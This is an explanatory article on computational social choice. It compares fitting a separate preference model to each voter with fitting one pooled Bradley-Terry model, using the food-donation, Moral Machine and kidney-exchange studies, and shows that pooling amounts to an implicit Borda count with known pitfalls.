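# Separate preference models for each voter, or one pooled model, before a collective decision

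## What are the two designs?

Some decisions made for a group come up too often, or too fast, to ask the group each time. Computational social choice is the branch of computer science that studies voting and other ways of combining preferences. Its researchers have developed a way to make such decisions by asking people about sample cases in advance, fitting a statistical model to the answers, and using the model to decide new cases. The questions are usually pairwise comparisons, in which one person chooses between two alternatives.

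People disagree, so the designer has to decide whether a model should represent one voter or all of them. In the per-voter design, the designer fits one model to each person's comparisons, predicts how each person would rank the options, and applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings. In the pooled design, the designer puts everyone's comparisons into one dataset, fits a single model, and chooses the option it scores highest.

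### One donation, handled twice

Suppose a grocery store in Pittsburgh has crates of food close to their expiry date, and several food pantries could use them. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with a local charity to build a system for choosing which organisation receives a donation. The charity's dispatchers each handle over 100 donations on a busy day. Donors, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and staff compared possible recipients two at a time, each described by features such as its distance from the donor, the poverty rate among its clients and when it last received a donation.

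Lee and colleagues used the per-voter design. A driver's answers produce a set of weights for her alone, which determine how much distance counts against a pantry and how much poverty counts in its favour. When a donation comes in, the software scores every pantry with her weights and ranks them. It does the same for every other participant, and a voting rule combines the rankings into a recommendation.

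A pooled version would use the same answers without tracking who gave them. The driver's and the staff member's choices would all go towards one set of weights, each pantry would get one score, and the food would go to the top scorer. The calculation would include no individual rankings and no vote.

### From answers to a model

Both designs usually rest on a random-utility model, which gives each alternative an average utility (how much the person tends to value it) plus random noise. At each comparison, the person in effect draws a new utility for each alternative and picks the alternative with the higher one. The noise is included because people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice.

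The model also has to cover alternatives that nobody has rated, since tomorrow's donation will come from a different shop. It does this by representing each alternative as a list of numbers x, one per feature, and the person's weights on those features as a list β of the same length. The average utility of an alternative is then β·x, the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.

What remains is the shape of the noise. The Thurstone-Mosteller model uses the normal distribution. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, give each draw a variance of 1/2, so that the difference between two independent draws has variance 1. The probability that the person picks x over z is then

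P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the share of the bell curve that lies to the left of a given value. The Bradley-Terry model puts the logistic function in place of Φ:

P(x over z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(x − z))).

Many authors write the Bradley-Terry model as p(x) / (p(x) + p(z)), with a positive score p for each alternative. Setting p equal to e raised to the average utility gives the same formula. Thurstone published his model in 1927, and Bradley and Terry published theirs in 1952. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) describes the two as the probit and logistic cases, respectively, of a generalised linear model. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) uses Bradley-Terry because it is easier to compute and gives nearly the same estimates as Thurstone's model.

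In an invented example, pantry x is 6 miles away and serves an area with 40% poverty, while pantry z is 2 miles away and serves an area with 15% poverty. A staff member's weights are −0.1 per mile and +0.03 per percentage point of poverty. Compared with z, x loses 0.4 for its four extra miles and gains 0.75 for its 25 extra points of poverty, so β·(x − z) is 0.35. The probability that she sends the food to x is Φ(0.35), or about 0.64.

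Both designs normally use maximum likelihood to estimate the weights β from the answers. The formula gives the probability of each recorded choice under a candidate β, and multiplying these probabilities together gives the likelihood of the whole record. The best estimate is the β that makes this likelihood largest. In practice one maximises its logarithm, which is the sum of log Φ(β·(X − Z)) over the n comparisons, where X is the option the person chose and Z is the one they rejected. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that this sum is concave in β, so it has no false peaks where a search could get stuck, and a computer can maximise it efficiently.

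Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, give a small example with Bradley-Terry scores. Out of 100 people asked about each pair of patients, 63 pick a over b, 72 pick a over c, and 58 pick b over c. With a's score fixed at 1.00, maximum likelihood puts b at 0.57 and c at 0.40. These scores imply counts of 64, 71 and 59, which differ slightly from the observed counts because two free scores can't match all three exactly.

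The two designs differ only in whose answers go into the sum. A per-voter fit runs the maximisation once per person, over that person's comparisons, and returns β₁, β₂ and so on. A pooled fit runs it once over everybody's comparisons and returns a single β, so the noise has to account for real differences between people, usually called heterogeneity, as well as inconsistency in each person's answers. Suppose the example also includes a driver who cares about poverty at the same +0.03 a point but minds distance three times as much, at −0.3 per mile. For him β·(x − z) is −0.45, and he would choose x about 33 times in 100. If both people answered the question many times, x would win around 48% of the combined answers. A pooled model would therefore score the two pantries almost level, even though the two people have fairly definite and opposite preferences.

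Freedman and colleagues also applied a pooled design to real answers. They recruited 289 people through an online platform to choose which of two fictional patients should get a kidney. The eight patient profiles differed in age, drinking and history of skin cancer, and everyone compared all 28 pairs, for 8,092 comparisons in total. One Bradley-Terry model gave a score of 1.00 to the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank and 0.10 to an otherwise identical patient who drank heavily. An allocation algorithm then used the scores to break ties between plans that would save the same number of people.

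Freedman, the first author, later criticised this step in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020). She observes that it assumes a population uniform enough for one utility function, and that the algorithm will always favour the light drinker although some respondents chose the heavy drinker. The scores imply that about 9 in 100 choices would favour the heavy drinker, but this minority doesn't affect the result when the software only checks which score is higher. In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, the exact sizes of the scores made very little difference to who got a kidney as long as their order stayed the same. The result therefore depends mainly on the order, and a pooled model produces only one order for the whole population.

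### From rankings to a decision

The per-voter design produces many rankings and needs a rule for combining them. The rule works on a preference profile, which is the collection of all voters' rankings. If it doesn't matter who holds which ranking, the profile can be summarized by the share of voters who hold each one. A fitted random-utility model actually gives a probability for every possible ranking rather than a single ranking. A designer can take one predicted ranking per voter, or average the probabilities over all voters to get the mean profile.

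Here is an invented profile for 19 voters and three pantries.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

Plurality counts only first places. The Borda count gives a pantry one point for every pantry a voter ranks below it, so with three pantries a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. Copeland's rule compares pantries in pairs and gives each pantry one point for every rival it beats by majority.

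| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 7 | 6 | 6 | A |
| Borda count | 16 | 21 | 20 | B |
| Copeland | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |

The same 19 people, with the same opinions, send the food to three different places. C beats both A and B by 10 votes to 9, and B beats A by 12 to 7. These majorities form a ranking without cycles, C then B then A. Kahng, Lee and colleagues, in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, treat Copeland as one of a family of majority-consistent rules, which always return such a ranking when one exists.

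If each voter answers all three questions in line with their ranking, pooling the answers gives 57 comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model with a free score for each pantry puts A at 0, C at 0.28 and B at 0.35 on the utility scale, so B gets the food under the pooled design. The model also estimates that a random voter would prefer B to C 52% of the time, but 10 of the 19 voters prefer C. On this profile, at least, the pooled model and the Borda count agree.

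The example with three winners from one profile was contrived, and voting rules may agree more often in real groups. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) tests this with personalised reward models, learned functions that score a language model's outputs by how much a given person is likely to prefer them. Juries of these models chose between responses under plurality, Borda, Copeland and a form of instant-runoff voting. When all the jurors came from one century's mix of moral values, every rule picked the same winner in 7 cases out of 9. The rules agreed less often when the juries were mixed. The choice of rule seems to matter most when voters differ most, which is also when the choice between one pooled model and separate models should matter most.

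### Where the per-voter design came from

In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) suggested, almost in passing, "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote" when a machine faces a moral dilemma. This was one way to aggregate people's values; another was to keep only the values that everyone shares. The machine could also adopt the values of a particular person or group instead of an aggregate. They didn't specify the models or the voting rule.

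Noothigattu and colleagues turned the idea into a working system for a driverless car whose brakes have failed, and which must hit one group of people or another. It has four steps:

1. Collect: ask each voter to compare pairs of outcomes, ideally a few dozen pairs.
2. Learn: fit a Thurstone-Mosteller model to each voter's answers.
3. Summarise: average the voters' weights into a summary model, a single model that replaces the individual ones from then on.
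4. Aggregate: when a dilemma arises, use the summary model to derive a preference profile over the outcomes on offer, and apply a voting rule to it.

The system is therefore a hybrid that learns a separate model for each voter but decides with a single model, because a car in an emergency has no time to run millions of them. The summary step isn't essential. In *Social Choice and AI*, a Harvard lecture, Procaccia (2026), one of the system's designers, presents the framework as data collection, learning and aggregation. Pairwise questions are optional too. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025), a logistic random-utility model stands in for each absent voter and is trained only on the options that voter approved in earlier rounds.

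The answers for the car came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors dilemmas in sessions of 13. Each dilemma is a pairwise comparison in which the car can sacrifice one group of characters or the other. Twenty-two features describe each outcome. One records whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, another records whether they were crossing legally, and the other 20 count the characters of each type, from pregnant women and male athletes to dogs. Noothigattu and colleagues added a 23rd feature, the total number of characters, which is the sum of those 20 counts. Some dilemmas isolate a single contrast, such as old against young, and others mix the characters at random.

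The dataset holds 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, about 14 each. It was collected to study how people judge such cases, not to steer cars, and Noothigattu and colleagues concede that voters may have been badly informed or not have thought for long. Still, few other collections of moral judgements are large enough to stress-test both designs.

### Three standards for comparing them

The first standard is how much data a design needs. With the Moral Machine answers, a per-voter fit has to estimate 23 weights from about 14 choices, whereas a pooled fit estimates the same number from 18 million. A smaller project can ask each person for more comparisons, and Kahng and colleagues report roughly 100 per voter for the food charity.

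Another criterion is fidelity to the intended voting rule. Kahng and colleagues treat the result that the rule would give on people's true preferences as the ideal, and study how likely a system is to reach it from imperfect predictions. Predicting individuals well does not guarantee this. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) compares methods for filling in missing votes in four online consultations, with over 90,000 participants and a million votes. Methods with similar accuracy on individual votes differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of support. For a pooled design, the intended rule must first be established, because the designer never had to name one.

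The last standard is the amount of computation needed, both to fit models beforehand and to reach each decision. Kahng and colleagues could predict every voter's ranking for each donation because the charity had few voters and didn't need split-second decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues had 1.3 million voters and needed decisions in the moments before a car crash, so they accepted some loss of fidelity in return for speed.

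## Which voting rule does a pooled model carry out?

In the 19-voter example, the pooled model and the Borda count both sent the food to pantry B. They agreed because a pooled Bradley-Terry model always ranks alternatives by Borda count when each alternative has its own score and every pair comes up equally often. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for data from people with differing preferences in *Distributional Preference Learning*, and Rajkumar and Agarwal had published similar results in 2014. A designer who pools everyone's answers has therefore chosen a voting rule, even if nobody discussed it.

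### From the likelihood to the Borda count

Give every alternative x a score s(x) of its own, unconnected to its features. Let q(x,y) be the share of answers to the question "x or y?" that favour x. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this share as σ(s(x) − s(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. When every pair has the same number of answers, maximum likelihood looks for the scores that maximise the sum, over all pairs, of

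q(x,y) log σ(s(x) − s(y)) + q(y,x) log σ(s(y) − s(x)).

At the maximum, the slope with respect to each score is zero. Each rival y contributes q(x,y) − σ(s(x) − s(y)) to the slope for x, which is the real share minus the predicted one. Setting the total to zero gives, for every x,

Σ σ(s(x) − s(y)) = Σ q(x,y),

where both sums run over the rivals of x. The right-hand side is the Borda count of x divided by the number of voters, because each voter's ranking gives x one win for every alternative below it. Call it B(x). The fit can get individual pairs wrong, but x's predicted shares have to add up to its real total.

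We still need to show that a higher total means a higher score. Adding ½ to both sides includes x's comparison with itself, since σ(0) = ½. The left side becomes F(s(x)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − s(y)) over all the alternatives y, including x. F is the same function for every alternative, and it increases with t. Since F(s(x)) = B(x) + ½, the alternative with the larger Borda count has the larger score.

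The theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes unlimited answers, pairs drawn uniformly at random, the same mix of people answering every pair, and a score for each alternative that can take any value. Unlimited answers are needed only to make the shares exact. The algebra also works for any finite dataset with equal numbers of answers per pair, as long as the Borda count is calculated from the recorded answers. Voters don't have to follow a Bradley-Terry model.

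Sometimes the likelihood has no maximum. If one alternative wins every comparison, for instance, raising its score always improves the fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty on large scores, which guarantees a unique solution and preserves the ordering result. But that result depends on the logistic function. Under the Thurstone-Mosteller model, each gap between real and predicted shares is multiplied by an extra factor that varies with the prediction, so the match with Borda is only approximate.

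### The majority's favourite can lose

Suppose 55 voters rank three alternatives a, b, c and the other 45 rank them b, c, a. A majority prefers a to both b and c, but the Borda count gives a 110 points, b 145 and c 45, so b wins. The pooled fit ranks the alternatives in the same order as the Borda count, with scores of about 0.53 for b and −0.99 for c when a's score is fixed at zero.

| Comparison | Real share | Predicted share |
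|---|---|---|
| a over b | 55% | 37% |
| a over c | 55% | 73% |
| b over c | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that 63% of people prefer b to a, when only 45% do. Each alternative's total is right, as it must be algebraically (a's two shares add up to 110% in both columns). But all three predictions are far from the real shares, and collecting more answers won't fix them, because the example already uses the exact shares.

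A per-voter design on the same 100 people could give either result, depending on the voting rule. Plurality and Copeland would choose a, and Borda would choose b. The pooled design doesn't allow a choice of rule.

A model that gives each alternative a single score also cannot predict majority cycles, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) modelled each choice as a majority vote among several independent random-utility models. A three-dimensional version of their model can represent cycles of any length and strength, as well as any set of pairwise probabilities among three alternatives.

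### A real case: who should get the kidney?

The kidney study by Freedman and colleagues fits the theorem well. Every respondent compared every pair of patients, so all pairs and all people count equally, and each patient type had its own score. The table lists the study's scores, with the share of comparisons each patient type would win if the scores were right.

| Patient | Score | Implied share of wins |
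|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 1.000 | 94% |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer | 0.236 | 77% |
| 30, drinks frequently, healthy | 0.103 | 63% |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 0.070 | 56% |
| 30, drinks frequently, cancer | 0.036 | 43% |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer | 0.024 | 36% |
| 70, drinks frequently, healthy | 0.012 | 24% |
| 70, drinks frequently, cancer | 0.003 | 7% |

Freedman and colleagues also counted how often respondents chose each patient. Respondents chose the first patient in the table 94.0% of the time, the second 76.8%, the fourth 56.1% and the fifth 43.5%, all within 0.2 percentage points of what the scores imply. Counting wins alone would have been enough to rank the patients, without fitting a model.

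As Noothigattu and colleagues observe, the study did not explicitly aggregate preferences or hold a vote, but it produced the same order as a Borda count of the respondents' choices would have.

Noothigattu and colleagues mainly object to the next step, in which the allocation algorithm adds up the scores of the patients in each plan, as if a score measured how much society gains from treating that patient. They point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it doesn't follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much, because nine in ten people may have had only a slight preference.

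The objection matters because the same fitted model can rank plans differently depending on the scale used for its scores. Suppose two plans each treat two people. The first treats the top and bottom patients in the table, for a total of 1.003. The second treats two 30-year-olds who have cancer and rarely drink, for a total of 0.472, so the first plan wins. But the Bradley-Terry model works equally well with the logarithms of these scores, which are the utilities s from the derivation. On that scale the totals are about −5.8 and −2.9, so the second plan wins. The respondents' choices give no reason to prefer either scale. The choice of scale probably did little damage in the kidney simulations, where the sizes of the scores hardly mattered. It could do more in an application that often has to choose between one strong candidate and two middling ones.

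### Whoever picks the questions can pick the winner

The kidney study showed every pair equally often, which is easy with eight patients and much harder with thousands of alternatives. In the 55/45 example, suppose people see the pair b–c less often than the other two pairs. b wins because everyone prefers it to c, so its lead shrinks as that comparison becomes rarer. Once b–c comes up less than one eighth as often as each of the other pairs, a wins.

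To check the figure, let b–c come up w times as often as each other pair, and suppose a and b both score zero. The condition for a becomes 0.5 + σ(−s(c)) = 1.1, so the model must predict that 60% prefer a to c. It must also predict that 60% prefer b to c, because a and b have the same score. The condition for b is then 0.5 + 0.6w = 0.45 + w, which gives w = 1/8.

A designer could get the same effect without singling out any pair, by including c in the survey less often. If the survey draws both members of each pair independently from a list, the pooled fit ranks alternatives by how often they beat a random draw from that list. In this example, a wins if c makes up less than a tenth of the draws, even though no voter's preferences have changed.

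Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, raise this problem for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The site fits one Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, and it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. Gölz and colleagues prove that for some ways of choosing pairs, the top-ranked model could be worse for the average user than another model by an unlimited factor. This is a worst case, and they don't claim that the real leaderboard is close to it. They also see no obvious way to extend the match with Borda to arbitrary choices of pairs, so a designer with very uneven data can't easily tell which voting rule the pooled model carries out.

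Pooling also gives more weight to voters who answer more questions. If each of the 55 voters answers twice as many questions as each of the 45, the 55 supply about 71% of the data and a wins. The outcome switches when they answer about 1.64 times as many. In the per-voter design, extra answers make the estimate of a voter's preferences more precise, but that voter still casts one ballot.

The designer can partly correct both problems by giving less weight to answers about common pairs and to answers from respondents who gave many, so that each pair and each person counts equally. This requires a record of who gave which answer, but not a separate model for each person. Reweighting can't help with pairs that nobody saw.

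### What pairwise shares leave out

Removing voters' identities discards information even when the data are perfectly balanced. In one population, half the people rank a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. In another, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so the pooled model gives all three alternatives the same score. But plurality gives a tie between a and c in the first population, where nobody ranks b first, and a three-way tie in the second.

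Borda and Copeland also give the same result for these populations, because both rules use only the pairwise shares. So the loss matters to a designer who wants plurality, instant-runoff voting or another rule that depends on whole rankings.

Two answers from each person would be enough to tell the two populations apart. In the first, everyone who prefers a to b also prefers b to c. In the second, only a third of the people who prefer a to b also prefer b to c. The difference is in how each person's answers are linked, which a per-voter model uses and a pooled model discards.

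A pooled model also loses information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from unlimited anonymous comparisons if each comparison shows only which option that person likes better. People make more mistakes when they care less, so the noise in their answers helps if a designer can see many answers from one person. Gölz and colleagues note that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to that person's answers alone would then recover her utilities, up to a constant. But when each answer comes from a different person, a 60% share for one option could mean that everyone leans slightly towards it, or that 60% clearly prefer it and 40% clearly prefer the other.

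### When scores have to follow features

So far each alternative has had its own score. Systems that must handle new alternatives use the weighted sum β·x instead, and this changes what the fit can do. The likelihood now gives one condition per feature and no longer one per alternative:

Σ [q(x,z) − σ(β·(x − z))] (x − z) = 0,

with the sum running over all pairs. An alternative's predicted wins no longer have to match its real wins, and the link to Borda breaks.

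*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) calls this setting linear social choice and tests it against two standard requirements. Under Pareto optimality, if every voter prefers x to z, the result must rank x above z. Under pairwise majority consistency, the result must match the majority ranking whenever some set of weights can produce that ranking. With free scores, Bradley-Terry satisfies Pareto optimality but fails pairwise majority consistency, as in the 55/45 example. With linear scores, it fails both. The paper's proof covers a broad family of convex loss functions, so switching to another common one doesn't help.

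A version of their counterexample has six options with two features each: a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1), c at (0, 0), and three near-copies, a′ at (1.99, 1), b′ at (0.99, 1) and c′ at (−0.01, 0.02). Sixty voters put weight 1 on both features and rank the options, from best to worst, a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The other forty put weight −1 on the first feature and 0 on the second, and rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. All the voters prefer c′ to c.

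If all pairs count equally, the pooled fit gives weights of about 0.26 and 0.02. Moving from c to c′ then lowers the score by 0.0026 on the first feature and raises it by only about 0.0005 on the second, so the model ranks c above c′ even though all 100 voters prefer c′. This happens because most of the comparisons are between the a, b and c groups, where the split is always 60–40. The first feature alone can roughly reproduce those splits, so the second gets almost no weight. Averaging the voters' own weights would give 0.2 and 0.6, which puts c′ above c, and an average of individual weights can never overturn a unanimous preference.

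The numbers in the original proof need a small correction, so those above follow *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). It points out that with majority weights of 1 and 1, the second feature of c′ must rise by more than the first falls, or the majority prefers c. Giving the majority a heavier weight on the second feature also fixes the example, and the theorem still holds.

Ge and colleagues first tried fitting the model to the direction of each majority, ignoring its size. This restores majority consistency but not Pareto optimality, and they prove that no linear rule based only on majority directions can have both. They instead propose leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which chooses among the rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It puts the option with the highest possible Copeland score first, then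 fills second place the same way, and so on. Each step is a small linear program, and the number of programs grows with the square of the number of options.

The rule satisfies both requirements. It needs the majority directions and the unanimous preferences, which a designer could estimate by sampling. Ge and colleagues also suggest fitting a model to each voter and using the predicted rankings, so separate voter models would be used to build a better single model. Their work is theoretical, and they don't claim that the rule outperforms existing methods in practice. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the two requirements less often than linear Bradley-Terry on synthetic and real data. Making it efficient for large numbers of options remains an open problem.

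Meeting these requirements doesn't protect a minority. In the survey's simulation of the six-option example with noisy answers, both the pooled fit and the leximax rule chose an option worth −2 to the forty voters, the lowest value any option has for them.

### How much welfare can Borda lose?

A voting rule either satisfies an axiom or doesn't. Distortion, which Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced in 2006, measures how much worse off people could be under a rule. It is the worst-case ratio of the best alternative's average utility to that of the rule's choice. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always chooses an alternative with the highest average utility, and a distortion of 4 means that its choice may give only a quarter of that utility.

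In the classical version, voters rank alternatives exactly by utility, and the rule uses only the rankings, not how much voters care. Borda does terribly in this setting, with unbounded distortion. Plurality does best among deterministic rules, with distortion on the order of m² for m alternatives, which is odd because it ignores everything below first place.

Gölz and colleagues replaced the exact voters with noisy ones. Each voter has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). In this formula β is a single number, not a list of weights, and a higher β means more reliable answers. If a voter would pick her worst possible option over her best 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. The bounds depend on the quantity

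K = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.34 at that value. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, later found a new bound for Borda and extended it to Copeland.

| Rule | Distortion | At β ≈ 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule, one answer per voter, many alternatives | at least K | 2.34 |
| Maximal lotteries | exactly K | 2.34 |
| Borda, Gölz and colleagues | at most K² | 5.50 |
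| Borda and Copeland, Alipour and Goyal | at most 2K | 4.69 |

The maximal lotteries rule picks an alternative at random, using odds that no other lottery beats on average in pairwise votes. For large β, the distortion of Borda and Copeland is at least roughly β, so the bound of 2K is close to the actual distortion. For Borda, the older bound of K² is still tighter when β is below about 3.8, meaning that voters pick their worst option over their best more than about 2% of the time. Plurality's distortion now grows with the number of alternatives or exponentially in β, whichever is smaller. Alipour and Goyal conclude that the old case for plurality came from assuming that voters never make mistakes.

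To see why no rule can do better than K with one answer per voter, suppose about 10.5% of people value a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and everything else at 0.05. With β at 4.6, the enthusiasts almost always choose a, and the others choose against it only slightly more often than not. Every pair splits 50–50. But a's average utility is about 0.10, while that of each alternative is about 0.045, a ratio of 2.3. No amount of anonymous data would reveal that a is better. With several answers from each person, a rule could in principle identify the enthusiasts, though Gölz and colleagues show that Borda and maximal lotteries don't.

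These guarantees apply when the scores and the choice of winner are unrestricted. When developers train a language model, they usually limit how far it may move from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues construct cases where, under such a limit, the pooled method's distortion grows exponentially in β, while that of a version of maximal lotteries stays at K.

### Is Borda a reasonable rule to end up with?

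In the 55/45 example, Borda picks b even though 55 people prefer a, which is a drawback if one cares about majorities. Many committees would still settle on b, because it is everyone's first or second choice and 45 people rank a last. If each person's utilities are 1, ½ and 0 for their first, second and third choices, the average is about 0.73 for b and 0.55 for a.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that Borda ranks alternatives by average utility when people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every alternative. Because Borda has limited distortion, needs only pairwise shares and is resistant to errors in predicted preferences as well, it seems a decent default for a designer who wants broadly acceptable outcomes.

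It does worse when some alternatives are much more divisive than others. In one experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues spread alternatives evenly between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility equaled the alternative's position. From 0.8 up, half the people got twice the position and the other half got nothing, so the average utility still equaled the position. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks the alternative at 1 level with the one at 0.45, even though the alternative at 1 has the highest average utility. Borda in effect replaces each person's utility for an alternative with the alternative's percentile in that person's ranking, so a huge gain counts for little more than a good one. Whether this is a fault depends on the case, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

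Under Borda, adding an alternative that has no chance of winning can also change the winner. Without c, a beats b by 55 to 45, but b wins once c is added. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the group's choice between a and b to depend only on how people compare those two. Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more alternatives, no rule except dictatorship can always produce a ranking, respect unanimity and meet this requirement. Copeland must therefore sometimes fail it too, but it always ranks first an alternative that beats every rival by majority. Under Borda, whoever draws up the list can make such an alternative lose by choosing which others to include.

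People who understand the rule can exploit it too. In the 55/45 example, if 36 of the 55 claim to prefer c to b, b drops to 109 points and a wins with 110. In a pooled survey, each of them would only need to lie on one question. Other voting rules have the same weakness in some elections, but here the participants may know about the rule when the designer doesn't.

Some objections to pooling apply to other voting rules as well as Borda. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the information is vital to the poorer users. The pooled model learns to leave this information out. With two alternatives, Borda, plurality and Copeland all follow the majority, so a per-voter design that votes on rankings would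 also leave it out. Fitting a separate model to each person helps the poorer students only if the designer also takes into account how much each person cares.

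## How much data does a separate model of each voter need?

A separate model learns from only one person's answers. The average Moral Machine voter gave 14 answers, and the model has 23 weights, so there are about 0.6 answers per weight. A pooled model fitted to the same dataset has nearly 800,000 answers per weight. The food charity had about 14 answers per weight for each voter, because its voters answered more questions and, as Kahng and colleagues report, compared organisations on only seven features.

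One of the 23 weights is redundant because the last feature is the total of the 20 character counts. Adding 1 to the weight on every count and subtracting 1 from the weight on the total changes no prediction, so no amount of data can determine how to split the weight between them in either design. That still leaves 22 free weights to estimate from 14 answers.

### When a model can match every answer

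For each answer, let d be the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one. A set of weights β matches the answer if β·d is positive. There are more weights than answers, so the voter's 14 difference vectors can be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If they are, some β solves all 14 equations β·d = 1 and therefore matches every answer. This would be true even if the voter had chosen each answer by tossing a coin.

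If some weights β predict every one of a voter's answers correctly, maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate. Any local maximum of the log-likelihood would also be a global one, but in this case there is no maximum. Doubling β doubles every β·d, which raises the probability the model assigns to each of the voter's answers and so raises the likelihood. As the weights are scaled up further, the likelihood approaches 1 without reaching it.

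The staff member in the grocery example has real weights of −0.1 per mile and +0.03 per point of poverty. Suppose she has answered two questions, agreeing to send food 4 miles further to reach an area 25 points poorer but declining to send it 6 miles further to reach one 10 points poorer. Her real weights give these two answers a joint probability of 0.39. Weights five times as large give 0.90, and weights ten times as large give 0.998. The probability keeps rising as the weights grow, so maximum likelihood estimation would make them far too large.

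Her answers also leave the proportions of her weights uncertain, since she might travel anywhere from 0.16 to 0.6 miles for each extra point of poverty. Suppose the next choice includes a pantry 2 miles further away in an area 10 points poorer. It should win if her rate is above 0.2 miles per point and lose if it is below. Both are consistent with her answers, so the prediction depends on which of the perfectly fitting sets of weights the software happens to return.

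Statisticians call this problem separation. Albert and Anderson showed in 1984 that a finite estimate exists only when the data are not separated, as *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) recounts. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) states that a logistic model has a maximum likelihood estimate if and only if no flat surface divides one kind of outcome from the other. For pairwise comparisons, this means the difference vectors must not all lie on one side of a plane through the origin.

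Having more answers than weights doesn't guarantee a finite estimate. If a voter chose 44 answers by coin toss, twice the number of free weights, there would normally still be an even chance that some β matched all of them, leaving no finite estimate. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, proved that in large logistic models with normally distributed features, the estimate switches abruptly from almost certainly existing to almost certainly not existing once the ratio of features to observations passes a threshold. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a wide range of models for two-way choices.

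The threshold also depends on how strongly the features determine the answers. A voter who follows her weights closely rarely contradicts herself, so she has to answer more questions than an erratic voter before her fitted weights are finite.

Noothigattu and colleagues describe plain maximum likelihood and do not mention separation or a way to handle it. When separation leaves the likelihood without a maximum, software still returns weights, but they depend on when it stops searching. The usual remedy is to penalise large weights (regularisation), but the fit then depends partly on the penalty the designer chooses. Another is to fit each voter's model partly on other voters' data.

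The overall size of the weights doesn't matter if the designer only wants one predicted ranking per voter, since the ranking depends on their proportions. It does matter if the designer averages ranking probabilities or the weights themselves across voters.

### What 30 or 100 comparisons achieve

Noothigattu and colleagues tested how many comparisons are enough by simulating voters whose true weights they knew. They gave each of 20 voters 10 random weights, drawn around a mean shared by all the voters. The voters compared random pairs of alternatives, with Thurstone-Mosteller noise in their choices, and the researchers fitted a model of each voter by maximum likelihood. They then checked whether the fitted weights gave the same Borda winner as the true weights among five new alternatives. A random guess would be right 20% of the time.

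| Simulation | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, 10 features, 5 alternatives | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| Same, with 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| Same as the first, with 3 alternatives | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Same as the first, with 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

A model with more features needs more comparisons from each voter. With 20 features, 100 comparisons per voter give only slightly better results than 30 comparisons with 10 features. The lowest ratio in the table is 1.5 answers per weight, and the Moral Machine data have less than half that. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 comparisons per voter may be too few for accurate individual models. They couldn't repeat the test on the real data because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would actually choose.

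Separation probably affects the simulation as well. Under its settings, noise reverses only about 6% of a voter's answers, or two in 30, and a model with 10 free weights can often still fit all 30 perfectly. If so, many of the fits at 30 comparisons had no finite maximum, and the scores in that column partly reflect where the optimiser stopped. The scores are still far better than chance, so the weights from an arbitrary perfect fit must usually point in roughly the right direction.

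### Why more voters help

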